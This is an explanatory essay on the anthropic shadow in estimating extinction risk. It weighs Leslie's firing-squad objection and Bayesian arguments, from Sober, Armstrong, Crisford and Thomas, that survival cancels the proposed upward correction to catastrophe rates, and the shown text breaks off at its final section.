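# Leslie's firing squad as an objection to the anthropic shadow

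## What the anthropic shadow says about past catastrophes

The anthropic shadow is a bias that may distort estimates of how likely humanity is to die out. Such estimates draw on the record of past disasters, but a disaster that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, concluded that the record therefore makes us underestimate the risk of extinction. Critics answer with the philosopher John Leslie's case of a prisoner who survives a firing squad and suspects that the squad meant to miss. They argue that a species that has survived for ages should likewise suspect that its world is safe.

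Both sides reason with Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The theorem calculates the posterior from the prior using the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and it lands heads three times. A fair coin does that one time in eight, and a two-headed coin always does. The likelihoods favour the two-headed coin by eight to one, so the probability that the coin is two-headed rises from 1/2 to 8/9.

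An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) retells a standard example of an ordinary selection effect, in which Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, but this tells her next to nothing about how many smaller fish there are, because the net would have let them through anyway. The intuition behind the anthropic shadow is that, similarly, we would find no fatal catastrophes in our past however likely they were. Thomas thinks this comparison is misleading.

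### A model with one catastrophe

The 2010 argument starts with a model of a single event, which Ćirković had already published in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). The model covers one stretch of the past and one kind of disaster, such as a supervolcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, which erupted in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. P is the chance that the disaster happens in that stretch, and Q is the chance that humans or their ancestors survive it if it does. The evidence, E, is that we exist now.

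History can then go three ways. The last column is for a thousand imaginary Earths with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, the values Ćirković and colleagues use as their example.

| What happens | Chance | Observers today? | Out of 1,000 Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 1 − P | Yes | 500 |
| Catastrophe, survived | PQ | Yes | 50 |
| Catastrophe, fatal | P(1 − Q) | No | 450 |

(The model ignores every other way in which we might have failed to evolve.) To find the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that we exist, drop the bottom row and ask what share of the remainder the middle row makes up:

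Pr(catastrophe | E) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

In the example that is 50 Earths out of 550, or 1/11. The chance of the catastrophe was 1/2 all along, but only one inhabited Earth in eleven has an eruption in its past. Ćirković and colleagues divide the chance by the posterior and call the result the "overconfidence parameter", η:

η = P ÷ [PQ / (1 − P + PQ)] = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

Here η = 0.55 / 0.1 = 5.5. The formula can also be written as η = P + (1 − P)/Q. If everybody always survives, Q is 1, η is 1 and there is no bias. If P is below 1, η grows without limit as Q approaches 0. With P = 0.5, η is 50.5 when Q is 0.01 and 500.5 when Q is 0.001. The bias is larger for rarer events. At Q = 0.1, lowering P from 0.5 to 0.01 raises η from 5.5 to 9.91.

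Nobody disputes this arithmetic, but it requires knowing P, which is what we are trying to estimate. Ćirković and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the actual probability is 5.5 times "our initial estimate", without explaining where that estimate came from. Thomas finds the passage hard to decipher and takes the estimate to be the observed frequency. On that reading, survivors see eruptions in about one period out of eleven, infer that the chance is about 1/11, and underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

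Ćirković and colleagues use "a priori distribution" for the real chances of events in nature and "a posteriori distribution" for the frequencies that scientists reconstruct from the geological record. In Bayesian usage, a prior is what a person believes before seeing the evidence. The similar terms make it easy to go from "the chance is 5.5 times the posterior" to "our estimate should be 5.5 times higher", and much of the later dispute is about whether that step is sound.

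### The severity-time diagram

Ćirković and colleagues use a diagram to extend the argument from a single event to a whole history of disasters. It plots severity against time, from the formation of the Earth to the present, with a boundary that slopes down towards the present. Disasters below the boundary are compatible with our being here now, and the region above it is the anthropic shadow. The boundary slopes because life can recover from a very severe disaster if it has enough time, and recovery from mass extinctions seems to take tens of millions of years. A footnote gives a fanciful example in which some dinosaurs were on their way to intelligence. The Chicxulub impact 65 million years ago would then probably have kept the Earth free of observers two million years later, but it plainly did not prevent observers one million years ago.

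The authors then plot the known impact craters by size and age. The corner of the plot for large, recent craters is empty, and Chicxulub is the one clear outlier. They point out that we could never find traces of a 100 km object that hit the Earth at any time in the past 545 million years. So the absence of such traces does not show that the chance of such an impact is close to zero.

The craters are weak evidence for the shadow. Large impacts are rare, so a short recent period would contain few of them even without selection, and geologists know the ages of many craters only roughly. Ćirković and colleagues themselves call the plot a "possible illustration".

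Selection could also have the opposite effect. In the 2007 paper, Ćirković argued that a smaller impactor at the time of Chicxulub would have prevented humans from existing just as surely as a larger one, because mammals needed the mass extinction. Observers who owe their existence to disasters will find disasters in their past even if the true rate is lower than their record suggests. The 2010 diagram leaves out this effect because it has only an upper boundary.

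### Which hazards fall under the shadow

The bias is supposed to affect hazards that could have destroyed our species or its predecessors, that remain sufficiently uncertain, and whose frequency we estimate mostly from records on Earth. Ćirković and colleagues list asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, and extreme solar flares.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) do not think these hazards are all equally exposed to the bias. Astronomers can watch supernovae in other galaxies, which reduces it. The Moon keeps its craters far better than the Earth does, though researchers cannot yet date large numbers of them, and most of the big ones come from an unusual bombardment about four billion years ago. Ćirković and his colleagues concede in a footnote that, for impacts, telescopic searches for nearby objects now matter more than counting craters.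 Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had gone further and described the measured rates of impacts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts as free of observer selection effects. That is hard to reconcile with the later paper's list of affected hazards, although Bostrom is an author of both papers.

That leaves supervolcanoes as the best case, as the 2010 paper says. Almost all the evidence of past eruptions is on Earth, and the eruptions can be terrible. Supervolcanism may have caused the end-Permian extinction about 251 million years ago, and Toba "conceivably" cut the human population to around a thousand.

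The anthropic shadow barely affects our estimates of some hazards. We could not learn from the Earth's history alone how likely a passing star or black hole is to wreck the solar system. But astronomers know roughly what is in our part of the galaxy and how massive it is, and none of that knowledge depends on the Earth having survived.

### The quarrel with Hut and Rees

The most pointed application is to particle physics. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it is not, a violent enough disturbance could start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so Q is 0 for such an event. In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a particle accelerator could set one off, and concluded there was no need to worry because cosmic rays already collide at far higher energies.

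Ćirković and colleagues discuss the argument that the natural rate of disaster must be low because the Earth and the Moon have survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic-ray bombardment. If the rate were, say, 10⁻⁵⁰ per year, even a tenfold increase from human experiments would be trivial. They reply that this reasoning should give us no comfort. Nobody could have observed the Earth after a vacuum decay, so they consider its survival a completely unreliable basis for estimating the rate.

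Hut and Rees's evidence extended far beyond the Earth and the Moon. According to Hut's summary in *Vacuum Stability*, they relied on collisions throughout our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a safety study by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues for the heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven, cites a figure of about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in that region. It compares this with the 2 × 10¹¹ collisions planned at the collider and puts an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability of a disaster.

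The wider evidence does not avoid the objection, though. A bubble that started anywhere in our past light cone and grew at the speed of light would already have reached us. Ćirković recognised this in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he wrote that observers everywhere will find no such disaster in their past light cone, whether such disasters are common or rare. This states the complaint better than the 2010 paper does.

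The anthropic shadow applies much less well to the other accelerator scares, microscopic black holes and "strangelets", which are hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touch. If cosmic rays had turned Mars into either, we would still be here to notice. Tegmark and Bostrom make this point about the planets from Mercury to Neptune, and identify vacuum decay as the exception. Ćirković and colleagues are therefore only partly right to accuse the safety report for the Large Hadron Collider of repeating Hut and Rees's error. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) do argue from the fact that the Earth still exists after cosmic-ray collisions equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes. But they also appeal to the survival of the Sun, other stars, white dwarfs and neutron stars. Their argument about vacuum bubbles is the one vulnerable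 to the criticism, because it rests on the continued existence of the universe.

The 2010 paper accepts one part of Hut and Rees's reasoning, that dangerous collisions are far more common in nature than they will be in any accelerator. This limits the human contribution only relative to the natural rate, so the natural rate still needs an upper bound. The paper takes one from Tegmark and Bostrom, who argue that if sterilising events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. They conclude that such events happen less than once per billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* disputes this bound, maintaining that the Earth's formation date gives no information about the rate.

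A calculation from physical theory would avoid the problem, much as astronomy does for passing stars. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that triggering the decay takes roughly a thousand overlapping Higgs bosons, which high-energy collisions are exponentially unlikely to produce. If that is right, cosmic-ray collisions are safe, and the argument for this doesn't rely on anyone having survived them.

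### Two claims under one name

The 2010 paper contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The no-update claim is that surviving gives us no evidence about the rate of events with Q = 0, such as vacuum decay. The correction claim is that for events with Q above 0, such as a Toba-scale eruption, the record contains some events, but we must revise their observed frequency upwards to get the true rate. The correction cannot simply be extended to Q = 0, because the observed frequency there is zero and η is infinite, so their product is undefined.

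Ćirković and colleagues write that we "systematically" underestimate these frequencies, and their flow chart for risk analysis includes a step for removing the bias. The entry *Anthropic shadow* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines the term the same way. Ćirković and colleagues don't give a usable procedure for the correction, and they say that accurate corrections will need more complex and realistic models.

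It is less clear that they make the no-update claim. They never state a general rule against learning from survival, and readers who attribute one to them rely mainly on the remarks about Q = 0. There they write that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to cause extinction. That could mean that survival is no evidence at all, or only that a clean record is a poor basis for a numerical estimate. The 2008 chapter is blunter, describing events that "completely destroy predictability", and Tegmark and Bostrom doubt that our survival rules out even frequent sterilisation. Sandberg, with Ord and Hillerbrand, made a milder claim in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), that the Earth's survival is not *sufficient* evidence of safety.

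The 2010 paper's own mathematics favours the mild reading. In a short section that extends the model to N periods, the authors calculate the probability that observers survive and find k disasters in their past. In terms of P and Q it is

C(N, k) × Pᵏ × (1 − P)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

where C(N, k) counts the ways of placing k disasters among N periods. For an empty record, k = 0, everything except (1 − P)ᴺ drops out. The authors remark that an empty record gives no information about how lethal the disasters are, which is correct, since Q has vanished. They do not remark that it gives plenty of information about how frequent they are. Four quiet periods have probability 0.66 if P is 0.1 and 0.06 if P is 0.5, so they favour the lower rate by more than ten to one, even for a disaster that nobody could survive.

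## What the survivor of a firing squad can infer

If quiet periods are evidence that a disaster is rare, then people can learn something from having survived, even if the disaster would have left nobody to observe it. Philosophers were arguing about this well before anyone wrote of an anthropic shadow, in debates about fine-tuning, the apparent fact that small changes to the basic features of the universe would have made life impossible. For example, the speed at which the early universe expanded may have had to be right to one part in 10⁵⁵ for galaxies to form. Some people thought fine-tuning needed no explanation, because nobody would be around to ask about it in a universe without life.

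In *Universes*, Leslie (1989) describes a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty sharpshooters miss. Leslie thinks the prisoner should conclude "I'm popular with the sharpshooters", unless there are immensely many firing squads and the prisoner is one of the rare survivors. He thinks it is inadequate for the prisoner to shrug and say that if they hadn't missed, there would be nobody to consider the matter.

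Leslie uses the story to argue that fine-tuning needs an explanation, and that either God or a vast number of varied universes would provide one. If there are many universes, some will probably suit life, and living things can only find themselves in one of those. But "otherwise we wouldn't be here" explains nothing if there is only one universe, because there is nothing to select from.

Later in the book Leslie returns to the squad and adds other cases. Someone who survives a snake bite should not cheerfully accept that such bites kill all but one victim in a billion. In another case, a randomiser is supposed to have a 99.99999999 per cent probability of setting off hydrogen bombs and ending all life on Earth. Leslie says that if somebody presses the button and people find themselves still alive, they ought to suspect a fault in the randomiser. This case closely resembles the question about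 past catastrophes, since nobody could have observed the other outcome.

The philosopher of religion Richard Swinburne gives a similar case in *The Existence of God* (second edition, 2004). A madman kidnaps a victim and locks him in a room with a machine that shuffles ten packs of cards and draws one card from each. Unless all ten are the ace of hearts, the machine will explode and kill the victim before he sees them. It draws ten aces of hearts. The victim suspects that someone rigged the machine, but the kidnapper tells him not to be surprised, because he could not have seen any other draw. Swinburne sides with the victim. A fair machine would produce this draw about once in 1.4 × 10¹⁷ attempts, so even if the victim had put the chance of rigging at one in a billion, he should now be almost certain of it.

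People often cite the card machine in debates about fine-tuned constants, but in this passage Swinburne is asking the more general question of why nature follows regular laws at all. He also makes a smaller reply to the kidnapper, which is that the world contains far more order than humans need to exist. There could be chaos beyond the Earth as long as it mostly didn't affect the Earth. So even if the kidnapper were right, our existence would not fully explain the order we see.

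### The calculation

Here is the prisoner's reasoning with invented numbers. Suppose that one squad in a thousand secretly means to miss, and that a prisoner facing such a squad always survives. The other squads mean to kill, and a prisoner survives them one time in a million. (Fifty marksmen who each missed independently one time in ten would all miss only once in 10⁵⁰ executions. The much larger figure of one in a million allows for fog, bad ammunition and anything else that could spoil every shot at once.)

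| The squad meant to | Prior | Chance of survival | Out of a billion prisoners | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Kill | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 999,000,000 | 999 |

Of the 1,000,999 survivors, 1,000,000 faced a squad that meant to miss. A prisoner who survives should therefore raise their probability that the squad meant to miss from 0.1 per cent to about 99.9 per cent.

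The prisoner's survival is evidence that the squad meant to miss, because survival is a million times more likely if it did. The statement "I could not have observed my death" is true and consistent with the table, since the chance that a prisoner observes being dead is zero whatever the squad intended. But it doesn't follow that survival is no evidence, which would require survival to be equally likely under both hypotheses.

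### Taking survival as given

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, argued in 2004 that fine-tuning is subject to an observation selection effect, and he took the same view of the firing squad. When we work out likelihoods, we have to allow for how we came to make the observation. For the prisoner, Sober thought, this means taking it as given that he is alive. Ignoring shots that merely wound, the likelihoods are then

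Pr(all missed | they meant to miss, and I am alive) = 1

Pr(all missed | they meant to kill, and I am alive) = 1

Their ratio is 1, so the prisoner learns nothing about the squad's intentions.

The equations are correct, but we could condition on any evidence in the same way. Given that a coin landed heads twenty times, the probability that it did so is 1, whether the coin is fair or two-headed. The argument also has the odd consequence that a spectator, who would have been alive either way, can conclude that the squad probably meant to miss, while the prisoner, who saw the same thing happen, cannot. Leslie had already mocked this way of disposing of puzzles, which would work just as well for the theory that the first man and woman formed when atoms happened to drift into the right positions.

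Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, replied that Sober's view would force him to reject obviously sound inferences in everyday cases. Weisberg thinks Sober was confused about which information belongs in the background when evaluating a likelihood. The background can reasonably include the rule that only a living prisoner can observe anything, but that rule leaves open whether this prisoner survives. If his survival is also put in the background, there is no evidence left to evaluate.

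In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), Sober changed his mind about the firing squad but not about fine-tuning. The prisoner was alive before the shots, so he can take that fact as given and treat his survival as evidence. He sees no parallel in fine-tuning, because nobody was alive before the physical constants took their values. Sober adds in a footnote that his verdict on fine-tuning might differ if the constants could switch between life-permitting and hostile values from moment to moment, because then there would be something to survive.

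The distinction matters for the anthropic shadow because humanity did not exist before most of the disasters in question. But existing beforehand may not be what makes the difference. Leslie also tells of a mad scientist who freezes a fertilised human ovum and goes fishing for ten seconds, with tackle that can catch only a fish 23.2576 inches long. If she catches nothing, she destroys the ovum. Suppose a boy grows from it, and she tells him that there was only one ovum and one attempt. Leslie says he should refuse to believe her, even though he was never waiting to learn his fate.

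### The Cold War version

The same dispute arose online over nuclear war. In a post called *Anthropics made easy?*, Stuart Armstrong asked whether our survival of the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. He had put the question to seven people at or around an effective altruism conference, and five got it wrong. He says it obviously is evidence, but admits that he hadn't realised this himself until a few months earlier.

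His argument is one line of Bayes's theorem:

Pr(safe | survival) = Pr(safe) × Pr(survival | safe) / Pr(survival)

Survival is more probable if the Cold War was safe than it is on average, because that is what "safe" means. The fraction Pr(survival | safe) / Pr(survival) is therefore above 1, and the probability that the Cold War was safe goes up. Armstrong thinks people go astray because they concentrate on a different and perfectly true sentence, that if we are having this conversation then humanity survived, however dangerous things were. That sentence is about the probability of survival given the conversation. The question was about the probability of safety given survival. (Armstrong has since marked the rest of the post, a general theory of anthropic probability, as obsolete, but this argument comes before that part.)

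A commenter, Said Achmiz, disagreed. Let S be "we observe that we have survived". Achmiz argued that the only alternative is that we observe that we have not survived, which is impossible. S would then have probability 1 whether the Cold War was safe or dangerous, so we could infer nothing from it. Armstrong replied that the correct alternative is "we do not observe that we have survived", which includes the case where nobody is left to observe anything and could well have happened.

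Armstrong backed this up with an example in which nobody dies. In it, a nuclear war would have turned us all into mutants, and the survivors of the peace say "we non-mutants observe that there was no war". Non-mutants could never observe a war, so by Achmiz's reasoning this statement also has probability 1, and non-mutants can learn nothing from the peace. Armstrong thought that anyone who accepted this would have to give up on probability. Achmiz objected that it is strange to count people as different observers because they have mutated, and insisted that the argument depends on dead people being unable to observe things.

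Another participant suggested why both calculations can look right. If someone already knows that he survived the Cold War, telling him again won't change his beliefs, but this is true of all old information. To find out what survival shows, we have to start from beliefs that don't yet include it, such as those of someone in 1950. The same participant illustrated this with a game show in which two of six contestants pass a hard challenge and three of six pass an easier one. A contestant who passed but doesn't know which challenge he faced should assign a probability of 3/5 to the easier one. The probability is the same even though nobody interviews the losers.

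Achmiz also raised a problem about betting. A man could safely promise to pay an astronomical sum if he ever observes that he has not survived, since he will never have to pay it. If bets reveal probabilities, he seems to be certain of surviving. But a survivor wants to know how dangerous the Cold War was, so the bet should be about that. One commenter imagined a being who tossed a coin beforehand and arranged for the Cold War to have a 25 per cent chance of killing him on heads and a 75 per cent chance on tails. His chance of surviving is then 75 per cent on heads and 25 per cent on tails, so if he survives he should be willing to bet on heads at odds of up to three to one, and he can collect if he wins.

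### Two guns

A version of Russian roulette makes the danger of ignoring survival easier to see. Two guns look identical, but one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. She must then play a second round, with either the same gun or the other one.

If her survival is no evidence, each gun is still equally likely to be the dangerous one, and she has no reason to prefer either. She might as well switch for a dollar. But consider how the two policies turn out over both rounds:

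Keep: ½ × 0.999² + ½ × 0.001² ≈ 0.499

Switch: 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001

A player who plans to keep her gun has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, and nearly all the danger is in the first. A player who plans to switch must fire the dangerous gun once, whichever she picks up first, so her chance of surviving both is about 0.1 per cent. A player who has survived the first round has a 99.8 per cent chance of surviving the second if she keeps her gun and a 0.2 per cent chance if she switches.

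This doesn't strictly prove that the probabilities have changed. Somebody could insist that the guns are still equally likely to be dangerous and that the player should keep hers because of a separate rule. But then those probabilities are no use for deciding what to do, and people usually estimate the risk of extinction to decide what to do about it.

Death doesn't make the case special. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, suggests checking this with a similar revolver game in which the players fire into the ground instead, and anyone whose gun goes off is sent home. The players who remain have exactly the same reasons for choosing one gun over the other as the survivors of the lethal version.

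### Nets and centenarians

Selection effects do exist, and not every survivor is in the position of Leslie's prisoner. Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes, so she learns almost nothing about small fish from her catch. In a second example, from Thomas, David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has ever had a fatal heart attack. He learns little or nothing about the diet, because he would have found some centenarians even if the diet were quite unhealthy.

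Thomas then changes each story slightly and gets the opposite verdict. In the new fishing story, Sarah knows that someone carefully designed her net to catch every fish in the pond, so she can infer from its six-inch holes that there are no small fish. In the new diet story, David chose his ten people at random when they were young, and all of them happened to reach 100. That would be good evidence for the diet. In all four cases, the observers could not have made the contrary observation, because Sarah's net could not have held a small fish and no living centenarian has died of a heart attack. So this impossibility cannot determine whether the evidence is worth anything.

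It helps to divide the evidence into two parts. One is the fact that guarantees the observation, such as the size of the holes or the age of David's group. Call this G. The other is the observation itself, O. For any hypothesis H,

Pr(G and O | H) = Pr(G | H) × Pr(O | G, H)

Given G, O is certain, so the last term is 1 under every hypothesis, and the comparison depends only on whether G is more probable under one hypothesis than another. In the ordinary fishing story it isn't, because the net would have had large holes whatever was in the pond. If someone designed the net to suit the fish, large holes are much more probable when all the fish are large. For the prisoner, G is the fact that he is alive after the shooting, which in the invented example is a million times more probable if the squad meant to miss.

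Suppose a journalist advertises for people who have survived a firing squad and interviews the ten who reply. She shouldn't conclude from their survival that squads usually miss, because with enough executions she would have found survivors even if squads rarely miss. But if she had picked ten prisoners the night before their executions and all ten had survived, she should be very suspicious.

Leslie also has a fishing story, which leads to the opposite conclusion from Sarah's. The tackle, like the mad scientist's, accepts only fish of 23.2576 inches, give or take one part in a million. If you catch one, you can't infer from its length that other lengths are rare in the lake, but you can infer something about the lake from having caught a fish at all. Perhaps it holds millions of fish of different lengths, or perhaps someone who wanted you to have a fish supper put in one of the right size.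 Leslie says you should immediately reject the idea that the lake held a single fish that happened to fit. Sarah's story leaves out this part of the evidence, because she was always likely to catch something.

### How much survival proves

Even if survival is evidence, it may be weak evidence. Dynomight imagines taking up "free solo chainsaw juggling", doing it every weekend for a few months without an accident and announcing that it is perfectly safe. A friend replies, "If you'd died, you wouldn't be here." Dynomight thinks the friend has a point, but that it has nothing special to do with observers. There are strong reasons to think juggling chainsaws is dangerous, and a few months of survival are not enough to outweigh them.

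Suppose the friend is 99 per cent sure that the hobby kills five per cent of jugglers each weekend, and thinks there is a one per cent chance that it is completely safe. The chance of surviving twelve weekends is 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent, if the hobby is dangerous, and 100 per cent if it is safe. Survival is less than twice as likely if the hobby is safe, so after twelve weekends the friend should still be about 98 per cent sure that it is dangerous.

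Dynomight's main example is nuclear war. Someone in 1962 estimates that a crisis as severe as the one over Cuba will happen in 4 per cent of years and that a quarter of such crises will lead to nuclear war, which makes the risk 1 per cent a year. The world then gets through 62 years without a nuclear war, which had about a 54 per cent chance of happening if the estimate was right. The less confident the person was in the estimate, the more it should fall. Dynomight's best guess drops from 1 per cent to 0.637 per cent with a prior spread over a wide range of annual risks, but only to 0.986 per cent with a prior concentrated near 1 per cent.

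If the prior puts all its weight on a single value, the estimate doesn't change. Dynomight illustrates this with a dinner at which the guests have to play Russian roulette. When the guests know that every revolver has bullets in exactly half its chambers, surviving a turn tells them nothing about the next one. The no-update claim is correct for the prisoner only if he, too, was already certain, in his case about what the squad intended. People who want to know how often supervolcanoes erupt are not in that position, because they are unsure of the rate.

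A long enough run of survival can also outweigh a strong prior. With the same invented numbers, the friend's 99 per cent would fall to about 0.3 per cent if the juggler were still alive after 200 weekends.

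## Why survival cancels the upward correction

The only evidence Leslie's prisoner has is that he is alive. People who study supervolcanoes also have a count of the eruptions that didn't kill everyone. The claim that an upward correction is needed is about that count, so someone could agree with Leslie about the firing squad and still think the count is too low.

Suppose the prisoner survives with one bullet wound, and nine hits in ten are fatal. Most prisoners with several wounds die, so the survivors of any particular squad will have fewer wounds than that squad usually inflicts. It therefore seems the prisoner should think his squad shot better than a single wound suggests. But his survival is still evidence that they shot badly, and we can't tell from Leslie's story which consideration is stronger.

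Eruptions work the same way, and the bias behind the overconfidence parameter of 5.5 is real. If you fix P and run history many times, the average frequency that survivors observe is below P. Toby Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, and Thomas both accept this. But they argue that survivors should not raise their estimates to correct for it, because survival is also evidence that P is low, and the two effects cancel exactly.

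### A blue sky and a quiet dog

Crisford imagines a planet where catastrophes never kill anyone, but each has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. After a million years the sky is still blue. The inhabitants might argue that planets with blue skies have usually had fewer catastrophes than their true rate implies, so they should revise their own count upwards. This is the same argument as the one for the correction claim, but without the deaths, and here it is plainly wrong. The inhabitants have forgotten that a sky is more likely to stay blue where catastrophes are rare. Once they account for both facts, their estimate is the same as if they had ignored the sky's colour.

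In Thomas's version, Jacob is bored at home and tosses his favourite coin to find out how biased it is. His dog, Gemma, is normally calm but gets excited by portraiture, and each time she sees heads there is a known chance that she barks. She never barks. Let P be the chance of heads and Q the chance that Gemma stays quiet when she sees one. Then

Pr(no barking | k heads, P) = Qᵏ

P does not appear on the right-hand side. The coin's bias affects the dog only through the number of heads, so once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the bias from the dog's silence.

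If we replace heads with eruptions and barking with extinction, we get the case Thomas calls Supervolcano. Each generation has one Earthling. Before each generation, an eruption occurs with chance P, and life survives each eruption with chance Q. Jack, the nth Earthling, knows Q and finds from the geological record that eruptions have happened with frequency f. Thomas argues that if n is large enough, Jack should become confident that P is close to f, exactly as if he had been tossing a coin.

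### One eruption in eleven periods

Suppose Q is 0.1 and the record covers eleven periods with one eruption, so the observed frequency is 1/11. According to the correction claim, we should multiply this by 5.5 and conclude that P is 1/2. To compare P = 1/11 with P = 1/2, imagine a million Earths with each value.

| Out of a million Earths | P = 1/11 | P = 1/2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one eruption, whether or not anyone survives | 385,543 | 5,371 | 72 to 1 |
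| Observers survive, with any number of eruptions | 391,035 | 1,393 | 281 to 1 |
| Observers survive and find exactly one eruption | 38,554 | 537 | 72 to 1 |

Survival alone favours the lower value of P, 1/11, over 1/2 by about 281 to 1. Of the surviving Earths where P is 1/2, 38.6 per cent have exactly one eruption in their past, compared with only 9.9 per cent where P is 1/11, because most of those survivors have had no eruptions. Given survival, then, a count of one eruption favours 1/2 by about 3.9 to 1. Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives 72, so the evidence as a whole favours 1/11 by 72 to 1.

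That is also the ratio in the top row, whether or not eruptions kill anyone. A single eruption wipes out nine in ten Earths in both columns, so the ratio between them stays the same.

Anyone who corrects the count upwards uses the 3.9 and leaves out the 281. Thomas calls this base-rate neglect, the mistake of a doctor who reads a test result without considering how common the disease is. Before Jack looks at the geological record, he knows that life has lasted for n generations, which should make him think P is low. Finding some eruptions should then raise his estimate, but from a low starting point.

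Survival still cancels the upward correction when the record is longer. With ten eruptions in 110 periods, the count given survival would favour 1/2 over 1/11 by more than 800,000 to 1, but survival itself would favour 1/11 by about 3 × 10²⁴ to 1.

### The same result in the 2010 paper

Ćirković and colleagues had the materials for this argument in their own model of N periods, where Q affects the probability of surviving k disasters only through the factor Qᵏ. They go on to assume uniform priors, treating every value of P between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and every value of Q too. They derive a joint distribution for the two quantities and plot it, but do not work out what it implies for P alone. (The constant in front of their distribution is upside down, which doesn't affect its shape.) The average value of P, weighted by how probable each value is after seeing the evidence, is

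estimate of P = (k + 1) / (N + 2)

The formula does not contain Q, because Qᵏ multiplies the probability by the same amount for every value of P. It is Laplace's rule of succession, which would give the same estimate for the same counts of coin tosses or rainy days. In the paper's plotted example, two disasters occur in four periods, so the estimate is 3/6, which equals the observed frequency. For one eruption in eleven periods, the estimate is 2/13, or about 0.15.

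This is a little higher than 1/11. For an empty record of eleven periods, the observed frequency is zero, but the estimate is 1/13. A survivor who uses the observed frequency as the estimate may well underestimate P, but so would someone who saw eleven dry days and concluded that it never rains. The gap between the estimate and the frequency comes from the prior, shrinks as the record gets longer, and is the same size whether the disasters are deadly or harmless.

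Ćirković and colleagues also planned to simulate many worlds with different rates and lethalities, and predicted that the parameters among the survivors would be "strongly biased". They would be, but towards low values of P, and this bias cancels the upward correction.

The cancellation depends on a complete count of past eruptions. Geologists have surely missed some old ones, but our survival is evidence that there were probably not many of these. Suppose geologists find only half of all eruptions. If eruptions are harmless, the best-fitting value of P is twice the observed frequency. If eruptions kill everyone nine times in ten, it is only about 5 per cent above the observed frequency, because many unseen eruptions would probably have killed us. An incomplete record therefore requires a smaller upward correction when the hazard is deadly.

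The cancellation also depends on the uniform priors treating P and Q as independent. Someone who thought that frequent eruptions tend to be mild could take surviving an eruption as a sign that eruptions are mild, and so perhaps frequent. This is an ordinary inference about volcanoes that a visitor from another planet could also make.

### The objection that we must condition on survival

In the comments on Crisford's post, Jonas Moss objected that the calculation uses the wrong likelihood. It takes a bird's-eye view of all planets, living and dead, whereas we have a worm's-eye view and can only ever examine a planet with survivors. Moss argued that we therefore have to condition on survival. In terms of P and Q, the likelihood becomes

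Pr(k eruptions | P, survival) = C(N, k) × (PQ)ᵏ × (1 − P)ᴺ⁻ᵏ / (1 − P + PQ)ᴺ

This is the calculation that favoured 1/2 by 3.9 to 1, and it shows what the correction claim requires more clearly than the 2010 paper does. The denominator is the probability of surviving all N periods. Dividing by it removes any evidence about P that survival provides.

Moss supported this with a case in which the upward correction is right. In it, you live outside the universe, and someone shows you a world after discarding every sample with a green sky. You were going to see a blue sky whatever the rate of catastrophes, so its colour is no evidence about the rate, and you should correct the count upwards. Crisford replied that our position is very different, especially if there is only one world, because nobody would have drawn another one for us if the Earth had died.

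Moss at first was happy to say that a survivor of the first round of the game with two guns learns nothing about her gun. After considering the second round, Moss concluded that it looks incoherent to take survival for granted when learning about the gun but allow for death when deciding whether to fire again. Moss then adopted the bird's-eye view, though "still uncomfortable" with pretending that we could have observed our own non-existence, and later marked the original comment as no longer endorsed.

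Will Howard raised a similar worry in an online discussion of Thomas's paper. In his game, someone repeatedly draws a ball from a jar and puts it back, and a red ball means extinction. Jack has survived many draws and must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10 per cent chance of extinction. If he trusts his record, he will always draw again, even if 20 per cent of the balls are red. Howard thought that Jack should stick to his prior. He withdrew the objection after writing a simulation in which trusting the record was the better strategy.

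To see why, suppose a thousand Jacks have jars that are 20 per cent red and another thousand have jars that are 5 per cent red. After twenty draws, about 12 of the first group and 358 of the second are alive. The 12 make a mistake if they draw again. But no survivor knows which kind of jar he has, and the average risk from another draw among all survivors is about 5.5 per cent, well below 10. Howard's original example looked bad for Jack because Howard fixed the jar at 20 per cent red and then asked how Jack would do, which is the same as fixing P.

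### Jack and Jill

Nobody's existence depends on the colour of the sky or on whether Gemma barks. The prisoner's survival depends on the squad, but he was alive before they fired. We, by contrast, would never have existed if an early supervolcano had killed our ancestors. Sober thought this kind of difference mattered for fine-tuning.

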